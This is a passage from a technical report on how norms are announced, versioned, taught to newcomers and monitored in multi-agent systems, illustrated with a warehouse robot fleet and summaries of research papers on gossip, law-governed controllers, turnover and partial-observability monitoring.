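Robots can also pass the change to one another. In a gossip scheme, they pair off at random every few steps and compare their norm sets, and the robot with the older set copies the newer one. If the broadcast missed two robots, each has an 18 in 19 chance that its next partner is up to date. Starting from a single informed robot is slower because the number of informed robots can at most double each round. Reaching all 20 takes at least five rounds, and usually more because some informed robots will meet each other.

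Gossip takes 10 conversations per round even when nothing has changed. It can also lengthen the mixed-version period if each robot switches as soon as it receives the new norm set, so the message should include a date for the switch. A robot joining the fleet may also bring in an old set, and one that has the new set may leave before passing it on.

The comparison has to handle repeals as well as additions. If robot 7 holds {R, B}, its partner holds {L, B} and they combine the two sets, both end up with {R, L, B} and must keep right and left at once. Each robot must therefore record that L replaced R, and keep that record for as long as any robot might still hold R. It also needs a way to check that a change came from the operator, such as a digital signature. Otherwise robot 12 could spread a false repeal of the loading-bay ban.

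A notice that every agent can read can also spread information without contacting each agent. Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008), in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, simulated a park with 100 agents, half of whom littered at the start. Some non-litterers punished litterers at a loss to themselves. When only 10% of the non-litterers were punishers, the losses wore them down and the whole society ended up littering. In another version, a source like a newspaper periodically reported the amount of litter, and other non-litterers could start punishing once the count passed 50, after which littering died out. With 25% punishers, littering died out either way, but faster with the newspaper.

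The newspaper reported the state of the park rather than a change of norm, and it worked by recruiting more punishers. The study calls it a common knowledge source, but agents chose whether to read it, so it did not create common knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense. A noticeboard in the warehouse would have the same limitation, since robot 7 might not read the new rule.

### Version labels

A robot that misses every announcement can still discover that its norms are out of date if other robots label their messages with their norm version. Let version 1 be {R, B} and version 2 be {L, B}. Before two robots pass, they exchange version numbers. If the numbers differ, both stop, and the robot with the lower number fetches the newer set.

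The label adds only a few bytes to a message, but the robots have to exchange it before they are close enough to collide. A robot that receives no label has to assume a mismatch, because a robot whose radio has failed is especially likely to have missed the change. A radio fault will therefore stop traffic even when both robots have the right rules.

Version numbers show which version is newer, but they can hide a conflict if two supervisors each issue a different version 2. A hash, which is a short code computed from the text of the norms, reveals the conflict because two different texts will almost certainly produce different codes. However, a hash does not show which text is newer, so a message may need both.

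### Effective dates and expiry dates

Announcing the change with a future effective date gives the message time to arrive before anyone acts on it. In Halpern and Moses's basic calculation, if a message sent at time t takes at most ε to arrive and the sender's and receiver's clocks differ by at most δ, it will have arrived by the time either clock reads t + ε + δ, which the sender can name in advance.

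In the warehouse, suppose a message that gets through takes at most 10 steps, any two clocks differ by at most 2 steps, and the operator sends three copies 5 steps apart. The last copy leaves 10 steps after the first and may take another 10 to arrive. Adding 2 for the clocks gives 22 steps.

The operator has to send the first copy of the announcement by step 68, 32 steps before the switch at step 100, because the robots need it before the temporary ban on entering the aisles begins at step 90. A first copy sent at step 78 would be early enough for the switch but not for the ban. The robots should also wait until their own clocks read 102 before entering on the left, in case a robot whose clock is 2 steps slow is still leaving on the right.

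Waiting for acknowledgements before resending takes longer. A reply may take 20 steps, so the third attempt is sent 40 steps after the first. The total becomes 52 steps, and the operator would have to start by step 38. The total is also 52 if robot 7 can spend 40 steps out of range behind the rack, because one copy has to be sent after it emerges. Even then, only one copy may be sent while robot 7 is in range, with a 10% risk that the robot misses it.

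Setting an effective date leaves the old norm in force until then. If someone has fallen in an aisle, 32 steps is too long to wait, and an order to stop is better because it helps even if only some robots receive it. Leniency towards robots that miss the date may be fair, but it won't prevent collisions.

Giving the old norm an expiry date deals with robots that never hear about the change. Suppose every robot's original program lets it enter an aisle only with a permit, which names the side to keep to and the step by which the robot must have left. Before the switch, the operator stops issuing keep-right permits. It waits for the last one to expire, plus 2 steps to allow for clock differences, and then starts issuing keep-left permits. If robot 7 misses all of this, it waits outside the aisles. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the robots don't have to switch together. They only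 have to avoid following different rules at the same time, which they can always do by stopping.

The drawback is lost work on ordinary days. If the operator sends each renewal once and 10% get lost, two of the 20 robots are idle on average. Sending each renewal three times cuts the idle share to one robot in a thousand, provided the losses are independent.

### Putting the norms in a local controller

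So far, each robot has had to know the new norm. In law-governed interaction, a separate program called a controller applies the norm for the agent. Minsky and Ungureanu's *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000) places a controller between each agent in a group and the network, and all the controllers carry the same "law", a set of rules about messages. An outgoing message goes first to the sender's controller, which applies the law based on the agent's recorded state and may forward, change or block the message. The receiver's controller applies the law again before delivering the message.

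In one of Minsky and Ungureanu's examples, clients may query a database only if they have a positive budget, and each query uses up one unit. The controller tracks the budget and blocks queries from a client with nothing left. The client doesn't need to know the details of the law, though it would plan badly if it didn't know about budgets at all. Minsky and Ungureanu were mainly concerned here with violations caused by bugs or ignorance. Protecting against malicious agents requires further measures, such as certified controllers and signed messages.

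Unlike a gate, a controller can also carry out some obligations. In a variant of the budget law, a client that makes no query for 10 seconds must return its budget, and the controller returns it if the client doesn't. But a controller monitors messages, not the warehouse floor, so it could not report robot 4's dropped load unless a sensor signaled the drop.

Each forwarded message carries a hash of the sender's law, and the receiving controller accepts the message only if that hash matches the hash of its own law. Suppose robots must ask a traffic computer for permission to enter an aisle. If robot 7's controller still has the old law after the switch, the traffic computer's controller rejects its request and robot 7 waits outside, causing a delay rather than a collision. During an update, however, the group splits into two parts that cannot communicate under the law, which can disrupt work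 that depends on both.

A later version of the system, described in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014), makes the separation less strict. It keeps the laws on a server and arranges them in a tree. Agents under different laws can identify each other's law by its hash, fetch the text and interact if both laws allow it. The root law's author can make some of its provisions irreversible, and every other law must respect those. The operator could put restrictions on messages to the loading bay in the root law and the traffic rule in a lower one, so that robots with different traffic rules would still share the restrictions.

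Minsky argues that nobody needs to distribute the laws to the controllers, because each agent chooses the law it will operate under. This explains how a controller gets its first law, but a running controller still has to learn of an amendment. *In Vivo Evolution of Policies that Govern a Distributed System* (Serban and Minsky, 2009) called safe change in a running system an important open problem and addressed it for law-governed interaction.

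The controllers' records make the problem harder. If a new law charges two units per query instead of one, clients pay different prices for the same service until every controller has updated. Somebody also has to decide what an unspent budget is worth under the new law. In the 2014 design, the law server is itself subject to the law, so the law can restrict who may make changes. Minsky listed other problems with changing the laws as still open.

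The controllers add little delay, about 50 microseconds for common laws in measurements Minsky reports from around 2000. A bigger limitation is that agents can bypass their controllers and communicate directly. If an essential service accepts only messages sent under the law, agents that need it have to comply, but this does not control what they do elsewhere.

### Duties that move between parts of a system

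Systems have to deliver individual duties as well as general norms. *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of an online marketplace with separate activities for negotiation, contracts, payment and delivery. When a client makes a payment they owe, a rule linking the activities creates a duty in the delivery activity to confirm to the client that the goods have arrived. If that duty is lost on the way, the client will get no confirmation, even if the general norms are identical everywhere.

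Splitting up the work avoids a central record of every duty, which *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues) describes as a bottleneck and a single point of failure. But it lets different activities impose conflicting duties on the same agent. For example, the payment activity might oblige a warehouse manager to confirm a delivery while a fraud check forbids sending that message. Gaertner and colleagues detect such conflicts by testing whether the obligation and the prohibition can refer to the same message, sent by the same agent in the same role.

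They also show that checking a whole design for conflicts in advance is computationally intractable, because too many combinations of events can occur. Their system therefore resolves conflicts as they arise, using an algorithm that runs separately in different parts of the system. A norm change can reach every agent intact and still conflict with a duty that was already on its way.

### Sending policies to AI agents

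*Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a shared knowledge base in which AI agents subscribe to subjects by meaning rather than keyword. Each item carries a machine-readable policy, such as a ban on using it for marketing or for training a model. The system notifies an agent about an item only if the item is close enough to the agent's interests, has passed review and has a policy that fits what the agent has declared about itself.

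Johnson tested this with 1,000 synthetic items and 50 agents holding 93 subscriptions. Without the policy check, the system sent 158 notifications, 78 of which broke a policy. With the check, it sent only the 80 permitted ones. As Johnson notes, a filter that applies fixed rules should achieve this, so the result confirms that the program works as designed. The check depends on agents describing themselves truthfully, and the test did not cover what agents did with the information they received.

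Two of the system's features would also help distribute norms. It looks up an agent's declarations in the agent's profile instead of copying them into each subscription, so a change to the profile applies to all of that agent's subscriptions at once. It also accepts policies written in different versions of the format and assumes the worst about any field left blank. A robot could similarly treat an aisle as closed if its norm set had no rule about which side to keep to.

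The operator should send a norm change to every agent it binds, whatever the agent's interests. Matching by meaning would be a poor way to announce norms because, with a minimum similarity score such as the 0.7 required in Johnson's test, a robot subscribed to traffic news might miss a new charging rule that also applies to it. For an agent that runs on a language model, the message should also name the rule being replaced, because adding "keep left" to a session whose prompt still contains "keep right" leaves the agent with both instructions.

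## Admitting late arrivals and handling departures

When robot 21 joins the warehouse fleet at step 150, it will not receive an announcement about the loading-bay ban, because announcements are sent only when rules change. Someone has to give newcomers the rules already in force. A departing robot causes a different problem, because it may have unfinished duties, a monitoring job, or knowledge that no other robot has.

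### An admission procedure

The operator can admit a robot in five steps:

1. Identify the robot and its owner, for example with a certificate from the manufacturer.
2. Assign it a role, such as carrier or inspector.
3. Send it the norms for that role, labelled with their version.
4. Check that it can interpret them.
5. Until it passes the check, keep it out of the aisles and the loading bay with gates or a local controller.

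The second and third steps require a record of which norms belong to which role. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, store this record as if-then rules. When an agent joins, the system assigns it a role based on its first action, such as choosing to be a buyer or a seller in an auction. After each event, such as a bid, a deadline, an arrival or a departure, a program checks which rules now apply and gives the resulting rights and duties to every agent in the relevant role.

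This design shows an agent its duties as they become active. That works for a buyer who has just won an auction and must pay. But a robot that first learns of the 15-step reporting deadline after dropping a load could not have planned for it, so the operator should also send the general norms at admission. If the system has only a few broad roles, each agent must sort through many norms while it works, and some may conflict. With narrower roles, the designer does more of that work, so each newcomer has less to learn.

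An agent can miss a norm change while it is being admitted. If a robot downloads the norms and only then starts listening for announcements, it will miss any change the operator announces in between. If it starts listening before the download, at worst it will receive the same change twice.

A robot can prove that the text arrived intact by returning its hash, but a short test gives better evidence that the robot can interpret it. The operator could describe ten situations and ask whether a given action is allowed in each. A robot that guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering all ten correctly. The test should include situations in which the robot's factory settings would give the wrong answer. For example, a robot from a warehouse where robots keep right could be asked about meeting another robot in an aisle. A robot that passes may still disobey the norms. If a robot fails, the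 operator can assign it to a fenced area where fewer norms apply.

### Deciding whether to join and stay

An agent that belongs to another company also has to decide whether joining is worthwhile. In *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004) propose that it join if the goals membership would help it achieve are at least as important to it as the goals its new duties would hinder. A robot whose main job is to collect goods from the loading bay should therefore not join a warehouse that bans robots from that area. To apply this test, the agent has to see the norms before it joins, so the operator should publish them where outsiders can read them.

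In this model, an agent that joins adopts the norms that apply to it but may break one for a more important goal. It adopts a norm introduced later only if a recognised authority issued the norm, the norm applies to the agent, the agent has not already adopted it, and the agent has a reason to stay. That reason may be its own goals, a duty it intends to fulfil, a favour it wants to return, a friend who needs help or a threat from another member.

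López y López and colleagues give the example of an agent that joins a credit bureau to borrow money and cannot leave until it repays the loan. In their formal model, however, an unpaid loan gives an agent a reason to stay only if it has decided to repay. Nothing in the model prevents a borrower that never meant to repay from leaving, so a real bureau would need collateral.

### What departing agents leave behind

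The operator should decide in advance who will take over each kind of unfinished business. The following defaults would suit the warehouse.

| Left behind | Example | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Duty with no bearer | An inspector leaves before its evening round | The next inspector |
| Duty owed to an absent agent | Robot 9 must return a tool to robot 3, which has gone | Robot 3's owner receives the tool |
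| Vacant monitoring role | The robot watching the loading bay leaves | A deputy named in advance |
| Unpaid sanction | Robot 12 leaves with 30 steps of its penalty left | Its owner pays a fee, or robot 12 serves the rest if it returns |
| Convention known only to the departed | Robots slow down at a corner where a door sometimes opens | Any robot it told before leaving, otherwise nobody |

The first row is the easiest if the norm names a role instead of an individual. Derakhshan and colleagues give the example of a club secretary who must send out an agenda a week before the annual meeting. If Harry, the current secretary, resigns, the duty passes to the new secretary. But some duties depend on what one agent knows. If robot 4 drops a load and leaves without reporting it, its successor doesn't know where the load is. The operator would have to assign someone a different duty, such as searching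 robot 4's last route.

An agent that takes over a role should inherit its duties but not the previous holder's penalties, or agents would refuse any role whose last holder had misbehaved. Debts to a departed agent should normally remain payable to that agent's owner. Otherwise, a debtor could gain by stalling until the creditor left.

Departures are easier to handle when an agent announces that it is leaving, because the operator can make it finish or hand over its duties before opening the gate. A robot that breaks down gives no notice, so the system has to infer its departure from silence. Robot 7 can be out of range behind the steel rack for 40 steps. With a limit of 30 steps, the system might reassign robot 7's duties while it was still working, and two robots would try to do the same job. A limit of 45 steps avoids this but is too long for the reporting rule. If robot 4 drops a load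 at step 95 and breaks down at step 97, the system doesn't detect the breakdown until step 142, 32 steps after the report was due. Urgent duties therefore need a backup from the start, such as a camera that also detects dropped loads.

### Agents that return under a new identity

A robot that leaves and comes back under the same name needs the current norms, because its old ones may be out of date, but it should keep its record of violations and debts. Some agents will try to escape their record by returning under a new name. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) points out that fines may be impossible to collect where agents can do this.

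Suppose robot 12 faces 50 steps out of service for entering the loading bay. Its owner withdraws it and readmits it as robot 22, which takes 10 steps. The robot is out of service for 10 steps instead of 50, and its new identity has a clean record.

The operator can deter this by making a new identity at least as burdensome as the largest penalty it could erase. Restricting every newcomer for 50 steps would do that but also punish honest newcomers. A deposit is fairer, since the operator can refund it once a departing robot has settled its duties and sanctions. The operator could also attach the record to the owner or to a certificate stored in the robot's hardware, but this works only if owners cannot easily set up new companies or obtain new certificates.

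### Paying agents to monitor one another

If only one robot monitors the loading bay and it leaves, violations go unrecorded and compliance appears to improve. Alechina and colleagues avoid relying on one monitor by giving all the agents a reason to monitor one another. Agents pay tokens to use the system's services and earn tokens by monitoring. The service fees fund the monitoring payments, so the scheme needs neither outside money nor fines.

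When an agent leaves, its tokens go with it, and newcomers start with none because an agent could otherwise spend its free tokens, leave and return under another name for more. Replacing agents this way reduces the number of tokens in circulation, so the system rescales the balances. Suppose 20 robots have 4 tokens each, 80 in total. If four newcomers replace four of them, only 64 tokens remain. Multiplying every balance by 1.25 gives the other 16 robots 5 tokens each and restores the total to 80. With too few tokens in circulation, agents couldn't pay for services, and with too many, they could live off their savings and stop monitoring.

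In some cases, this scheme achieves perfect monitoring, in which no violation goes unnoticed. When agents choose whether to commit violations, however, perfect monitoring does not last. Agents that are sure to be caught stop breaking the norms, and monitors that earn tokens only by finding violations then earn nothing and stop looking. Alechina and colleagues prove that the system can still make the probability of a violation arbitrarily small, though not zero. Their simulations show that these results hold with as few as 1,000 agents. With only 20 robots, chance would have a larger effect on who held the tokens.

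The scheme does not solve the problem of missing norms. Robot 21 has no tokens and must monitor others to earn some, but it cannot recognise a violation of a ban it has not learned. It therefore still needs the admission procedure before it can take part.

### How turnover creates ignorance

Admission sometimes fails, and it cannot pass on a convention that nobody has written down. A simple model, devised here rather than taken from the literature, estimates how much ignorance then builds up. In each period, newcomers without the norm replace a randomly chosen share d of the population. A share l of all the agents that lack the norm then learn it. If u is the unaware share at the end of one period, the share at the end of the next is

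(1 − l) × [(1 − d)u + d]

The bracket contains the unaware agents that stayed plus the newcomers, and 1 − l is the fraction of them that fail to learn. In the long run, the unaware share settles at the value that this formula leaves unchanged:

u* = (1 − l)d / (1 − (1 − l)(1 − d))

If one of the 20 robots is replaced each period (d = 0.05) and 20% of the unaware robots learn the norm (l = 0.2), the long-run share of unaware robots is about 17%, or 3.3 robots on average. Just after each replacement it is 21%. If every robot knows the norm at the start, 4% are unaware after one period and nearly 16% after ten. If nobody learns, the unaware share rises toward 100% and passes 50% in the 14th period.

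| Share replaced per period | 10% of the unaware learn | 20% learn | 50% learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 31% | 17% | 5% |
| 20% | 64% | 44% | 17% |

A good admission procedure reduces all of these figures in proportion to the share of newcomers who receive the norm on arrival. If 90% receive it, the 17% falls to 1.7%.

The model assumes that every agent is equally likely to leave. If the newest robot always left, 19 robots would keep their knowledge and the long-run share would be only 4%. The model also assumes that the chance of learning the norm does not depend on how many others know it. This may be reasonable if newcomers can look up the norm, but not if they have to learn it by watching agents that already follow it.

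To allow for that, suppose an unaware agent's chance of learning is b times the share of the population that knows the norm just after the replacements. Each loss of an informed agent then makes it harder for the next newcomer to learn. With d = 0.05 and b = 0.2, the unaware share settles at 22% instead of 17%. If b is no greater than d / (1 − d), about 0.053 here, the norm eventually disappears.

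In a simulation in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), some norms survived turnover and others disappeared. Six agents, two in each of three roles, lived among apple fields and a river. Three knew the norms at the start. When an agent reached the end of its fixed lifespan, a newcomer replaced it. The newcomer began with little belief in any norm and learned by watching the others.

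A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, with one replaced about every eight steps. Duties, such as the cleaners' obligation to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty, died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. A newcomer could learn the ban from all five other agents, but a duty specific to its role only from the one other agent in that role.

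Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest another possible cause. Every 10 steps, the agents randomly selected which norms to follow from those they believed in, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through and gave others less to learn from. The duties might have lasted longer without this random switching. Still, an operator who has time to write down only some of the norms should start with duties that few agents perform.

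### Gossip that never settles

Some conventions are quantities, such as the gap a robot leaves behind the one in front. Robots could agree on a gap by gossip, in which random pairs meet and both robots adopt the average of their preferred gaps. In a fixed population, the preferred gaps converge. Hendrickx and Martin (2017) prove in *Open Multi-Agent Systems* that such values never fully converge if newcomers with random values keep replacing existing agents.

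Suppose each event is a replacement with probability p and otherwise a gossip meeting. Let n be the number of agents and σ² the variance of the newcomers' values. Each meeting reduces the expected variance within the group by a factor of 1 − 1/n, while replacements keep adding new differences. In the long run, the expected variance is

σ² × 2p(n − 1) / (p + 2n − 1)

For a large population this is close to pσ². If one event in 20 is a replacement, the remaining variance is about 5% of the newcomers' variance. If the standard deviation of newcomers' preferred gaps is 50 cm, the standard deviation within the fleet is about 11 cm.

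Hendrickx and Martin found that arrivals can sustain substantial disagreement even if nobody leaves. With an average of five meetings between arrivals, the variance in a large, growing group settles at about 17% of the newcomers' variance (σ²/6). If all the agents had arrived first and then held the same number of meetings per agent, only 0.7% would remain. Disagreement does shrink to zero if the average number of meetings between arrivals grows without limit.

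*Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to continuous time and to populations whose size varies. When agents arrive at a constant rate, the long-run disagreement is at most about σ²/γ, where γ is the gossip rate divided by the rate at which each agent leaves. An operator can therefore reduce disagreement by making robots talk more often or stay longer. For a fixed population of 50 agents, the average of 10,000 simulated runs closely matched the theory. The results assume that agents leave at random and that messages arrive without delay or noise, so they may be too optimistic if the best-informed robots tend to leave first.

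Robots cannot settle whether to keep left or right by averaging, because a robot halfway between the two would drive down the middle of the aisle. They should instead copy the official text of this norm, and of any other norm that has one.

### Norms that emerge while members change

Agents can also develop a norm that nobody designed, even if none of them stays long enough to learn it alone. *Silk* (Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues, 2016) simulated traffic in which a central program watched for conflicts and recommended norms. Each vehicle decided whether to accept a recommendation, and when it left, it passed its experience to incoming vehicles of the same type. The central program could also impose laws that vehicles could not break (Mashayekhi, *Regulation of Open Normative Multiagent Systems*, 2016).

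A later system, Cha, removed the central program. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) tested it at a simulated intersection. Each vehicle that might collide with another chose to go or stop, recorded how well the choice worked, and shared this record with newcomers travelling in the same direction.

When traffic was equally heavy in both directions, north–south vehicles learned to go first in 508 of 1,000 runs, and east–west vehicles in the other 492. When north–south traffic was 30% heavier, east–west vehicles took about 25,000 time steps to learn to stop. After the researchers reversed the traffic pattern, the vehicles learned the opposite rule in about 6,000 steps. A vehicle could cross in 19 steps if it wasn't delayed. The original norm took about 1,300 times that long to form, which was possible only because vehicles passed on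 what they had learned.

Average travel time was 11.79% lower with Cha than with Silk, and 18.55% lower than with traffic lights that responded to arriving vehicles. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing experience, since Cha and Silk differ in other ways. Cha's vehicles also collided often during the first 20,000 steps, so a warehouse operator would want robots to do this early learning in a simulator. The experiment assumed that vehicles shared their experience truthfully, but a competitor's robot might mislead newcomers. Silk's agents pass on their experience only when they leave, so an agent that breaks down before then passes on nothing.

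Cooperation can also decline from one generation to the next. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of 12 language-model agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those using GPT-4o. Runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. An operator who relies on existing agents to teach newcomers should test the newcomers after each large round of replacements, before the last agents that know the convention leave.

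## Measuring how much ignorance a system tolerates and noticing a missing norm

Announcements and admission procedures sometimes fail, so a builder should expect that some agents won't know some norms. The builder then has to work out how many uninformed agents the system can tolerate and how anyone will notice when an agent is missing a norm.

### How many agents can fail to comply

*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) defines several measures of whether a norm still works when some agents don't comply. Their 2009 paper, *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, extends this work. In their model, a system moves from state to state in steps, each taken by a single agent, and a norm is a set of forbidden steps. If only some agents comply, the model removes the compliant agents' forbidden steps and keeps everyone else's. The norm works if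 the designer's objective holds in the system that remains.

- A group of agents is sufficient if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whichever other agents also comply.
- A group is necessary if the objective fails whenever any of its members does not comply.
- A norm is k-sufficient if every group of k agents is sufficient.
- The resilience of a norm is the largest number r such that the objective holds whenever at most r agents fail to comply, whoever they are. With n agents, the norm is then (n − r)-sufficient.

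In one example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. Under the norm, once an agent holds everything it needs, it must release it all on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to keep getting what it needs.

If either a or b ignores the norm, it can keep the printer forever and the other will never print, so both must comply. Their compliance alone is not sufficient, because c and d could each keep a scanner, leaving none for b. It is sufficient if either c or d also complies. The system can therefore tolerate non-compliance by c or d, but not both, and its resilience is zero because it cannot tolerate non-compliance by a or b. If a leaves, b has no rival for the printer, compliance by any two of the remaining three agents is sufficient,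 and the resilience rises to 1.

Deciding whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, which makes it about as hard as finding a useful social law. One reason is that extra compliance can defeat some objectives. If the objective is to keep some event possible, each agent that complies removes steps that might have led to it. Extra compliance never defeats objectives that require something to hold in every possible course of events, as many safety objectives do. For these, it is enough to check the case where only that group complies, which takes polynomial time. Finding the resilience can still take many such checks. To confirm that 20 robots tolerate any five non-compliers, a program may have to test 15,504 groups of 15.

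Ågotnes and colleagues point out that if a norm forbids only what it must to achieve the objective, every agent it restricts has to comply for the objective to be met. To tolerate some non-compliance, a designer therefore has to include restrictions that would be superfluous if everyone obeyed.

### Two tolerance calculations

The following two cases were devised for this report. In the first, an aisle is too narrow for robots to pass or turn around, and a norm requires them to enter from the north. If one uninformed robot enters from the south and meets another robot, neither can move forward and traffic backs up behind them, so the resilience is zero. With 20 robots, each with a 1% chance of lacking the norm, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Getting that below 1% would require a chance of about 0.05% per robot. Installing a gate that blocks entry from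 the south is probably easier.

In the second case, 20 robots charge at the same time on a circuit that carries 30 units of power. A norm limits each robot to 1 unit, and a robot that lacks the norm draws 3. With u uninformed robots, the load is

(20 − u) + 3u = 20 + 2u

This stays within 30 units if u is at most 5, so the resilience is 5. A sixth uninformed robot raises the load to 32 and trips the breaker. More generally, if n robots share a capacity of c, and each informed robot draws a and each uninformed one draws b, the system tolerates (c − na) / (b − a) uninformed robots, rounded down. Adding robots lowers the tolerance even if all the newcomers know the norm. A fleet of 24 tolerates three uninformed robots, and a fleet of 30 tolerates none.

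The number of uninformed robots can exceed the limit even when the average is within it. Suppose each of the 20 robots independently has a one-in-six chance of lacking the norm, about the long-run share in the earlier turnover example. On average 3.3 robots are uninformed, but there is a 10% chance that six or more are.

### What the count leaves out when the cause is ignorance

Ågotnes and colleagues mention a failed message as one cause of non-compliance, along with deliberate choice and computer viruses, but their measures are the same for every cause. Resilience is therefore a conservative estimate of how much ignorance a system tolerates. A non-complying agent in the model may take any step available to it, including any that an uninformed agent might take. An uninformed robot may also comply by luck, for example if its battery accepts only 1 unit.

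The resilience doesn't measure how likely the system is to exceed it, and ignorance often affects several agents at once. If six robots from one manufacturer received the same faulty installation file, all six would lack the charging norm, and the breaker would trip the first time the whole fleet charged. Robots that choose to disobey may do so for unrelated reasons, but a builder who assumes that failures from ignorance are also independent will underestimate their risk.

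Counting non-compliers also treats knowledge as all or nothing. Rauwolf, Balke and De Vos (2013), in *Modelling Normative Awareness*, distinguish between perceiving a norm, understanding it and using it to predict future states of the system. A robot might have the text of the charging norm but not know that the limit applies to its backup battery. Or it might understand the limit but not foresee that its extra draw will cut power to the others.

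Finally, the number of uninformed agents changes as agents learn and forget. In Ågotnes and colleagues' logic, an agent that starts to comply can never stop, so the logic cannot describe a robot that learns a norm and later forgets it. They suggest adding a way to release agents from compliance.

### Signs that an agent can notice

An agent cannot search its own record for a norm that isn't there, but it may notice events that its record fails to explain.

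| Sign | Example | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained sanction | Robot 21 leaves the loading bay and loses 50 steps of service | The monitor confused it with another robot, or the sanction is for something it did earlier |
| Refused request | The traffic computer will not let it into an aisle | The aisle is full, or the computer has failed |
| Failed coordination | It keeps meeting other robots head-on | The other robots are the uninformed ones, or its position sensor is faulty |
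| Version mismatch | Another robot's message carries a newer version label | The new version changes only the wording, or only norms for other roles |

Failed coordination is hard to interpret because it involves two robots, and either may be at fault. Suppose exactly one of the 20 robots still keeps right, each is equally likely to be that robot, and they meet at random. The outdated robot conflicts with every robot it meets, while any other robot has a 1 in 19 chance of conflict per meeting. A robot therefore has a 50% chance of being the outdated one after one conflict, and a 95% chance after two in a row. During a changeover, when half the fleet may be out of date, two conflicts in a row are weak evidence that a robot is outdated.

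Some gaps produce no signs, for example if robot 21 never gets a job near the loading bay.

### Signs that a monitor can notice

A monitor can compare agents by when they joined. If agents are breaking a norm because they don't know it, the violators are likely to include many recent arrivals. Suppose four of the 20 robots joined recently, and five robots have entered the loading bay, including all four newcomers. If time in the fleet made no difference, the chance of all four newcomers being among the five would be 16 in 15,504, or about 0.1%. The monitor should count robots rather than violations, because one newcomer entering the bay ten times could otherwise look like a pattern.

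Such a cluster can have other causes. The dispatcher may send newcomers near the bay more often, so the monitor should compare violations per trip. Staff may watch newcomers more closely. An owner may have readmitted a repeat offender under a new name, in which case the apparent newcomer already knows the rule.

A rise in violations just after a norm changes suggests that some agents did not receive the announcement, though the new norm may instead be harder to obey, or the monitor may be out of date. For example, a camera program that still applies the old keep-right rule would report every robot that correctly keeps left.

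The monitor can test its suspicion by telling the violators the rule and watching what they do next. Robot 21 should then stay out of the bay, while robot 12, which already knew the rule, has no new reason to. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes separating observing behaviour, assessing the type of disobedience and choosing a response. For example, it proposes sanctioning trolls without letting their violations influence how the norms are reformed.

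### When the monitor cannot see every action

Most monitors see only part of what happens. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) shows how a monitor can infer some of the rest. In the paper's example, three robots move among six offices, and a norm forbids them to enter an occupied office. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. At the start, robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. All three move, but the cameras capture only robot 1 going from a to b.

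On the next step, a camera shows robot 3 leaving office a, so robot 3 must have moved there from e. Robot 1 was in office a at the start of that move, so robot 3 broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an identified violation because the monitor has worked out the exact action. Robot 2 could have gone only to a or e, and both were occupied, so it broke the norm either way. This is a discovered violation because the monitor doesn't know which office robot 2 entered.

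Of the two violations, only Robot 3's may be evidence of ignorance. Robot 3 could have moved to office f, which was empty, so it either didn't know the norm or chose to break it. Robot 2 had no lawful move, and every robot in the example has to move at each step, so its violation doesn't show whether it knew the norm. Criado and Such note that cases like this can be a sign of a badly designed norm, or of an agent that got itself into a position where it had to break the rules.

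They tested the method in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots moving at random. The full version of the method considers every combination of unseen actions, which takes too long in a large building. A faster version considers each unseen robot's possible actions separately, and produced these results:

| Share of corridors with cameras | Violations found from observed moves alone | Identified with inference | Also discovered |
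|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

In a more complicated simulation with random actions and several norms, the full method found noticeably more violations than the faster one. Both methods need an accurate model of what each action requires and causes.

With partial coverage, the monitor can establish that an agent broke a prohibition or fulfilled an obligation, because seeing one action is enough to prove either. It cannot establish that an agent failed to act, because the agent may have acted unseen. Ignorance of an obligation is therefore harder to detect than ignorance of a prohibition. If the operator requires all dropped-load reports to go through one channel, a missing report can be detected there, provided someone saw the drop. Uneven coverage can also create a false cluster if most of the cameras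 are in the aisles that newcomers use.

### Losing a norm once known

An agent can also lose a norm. A robot may return to its factory settings after a crash, or a technician may restore a backup that predates the norm. An agent built on a language model can lose a norm during a long task, because the model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When the task approaches that limit, the software around the model typically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. A norm that exists only in that conversation is lost if the summary omits it.

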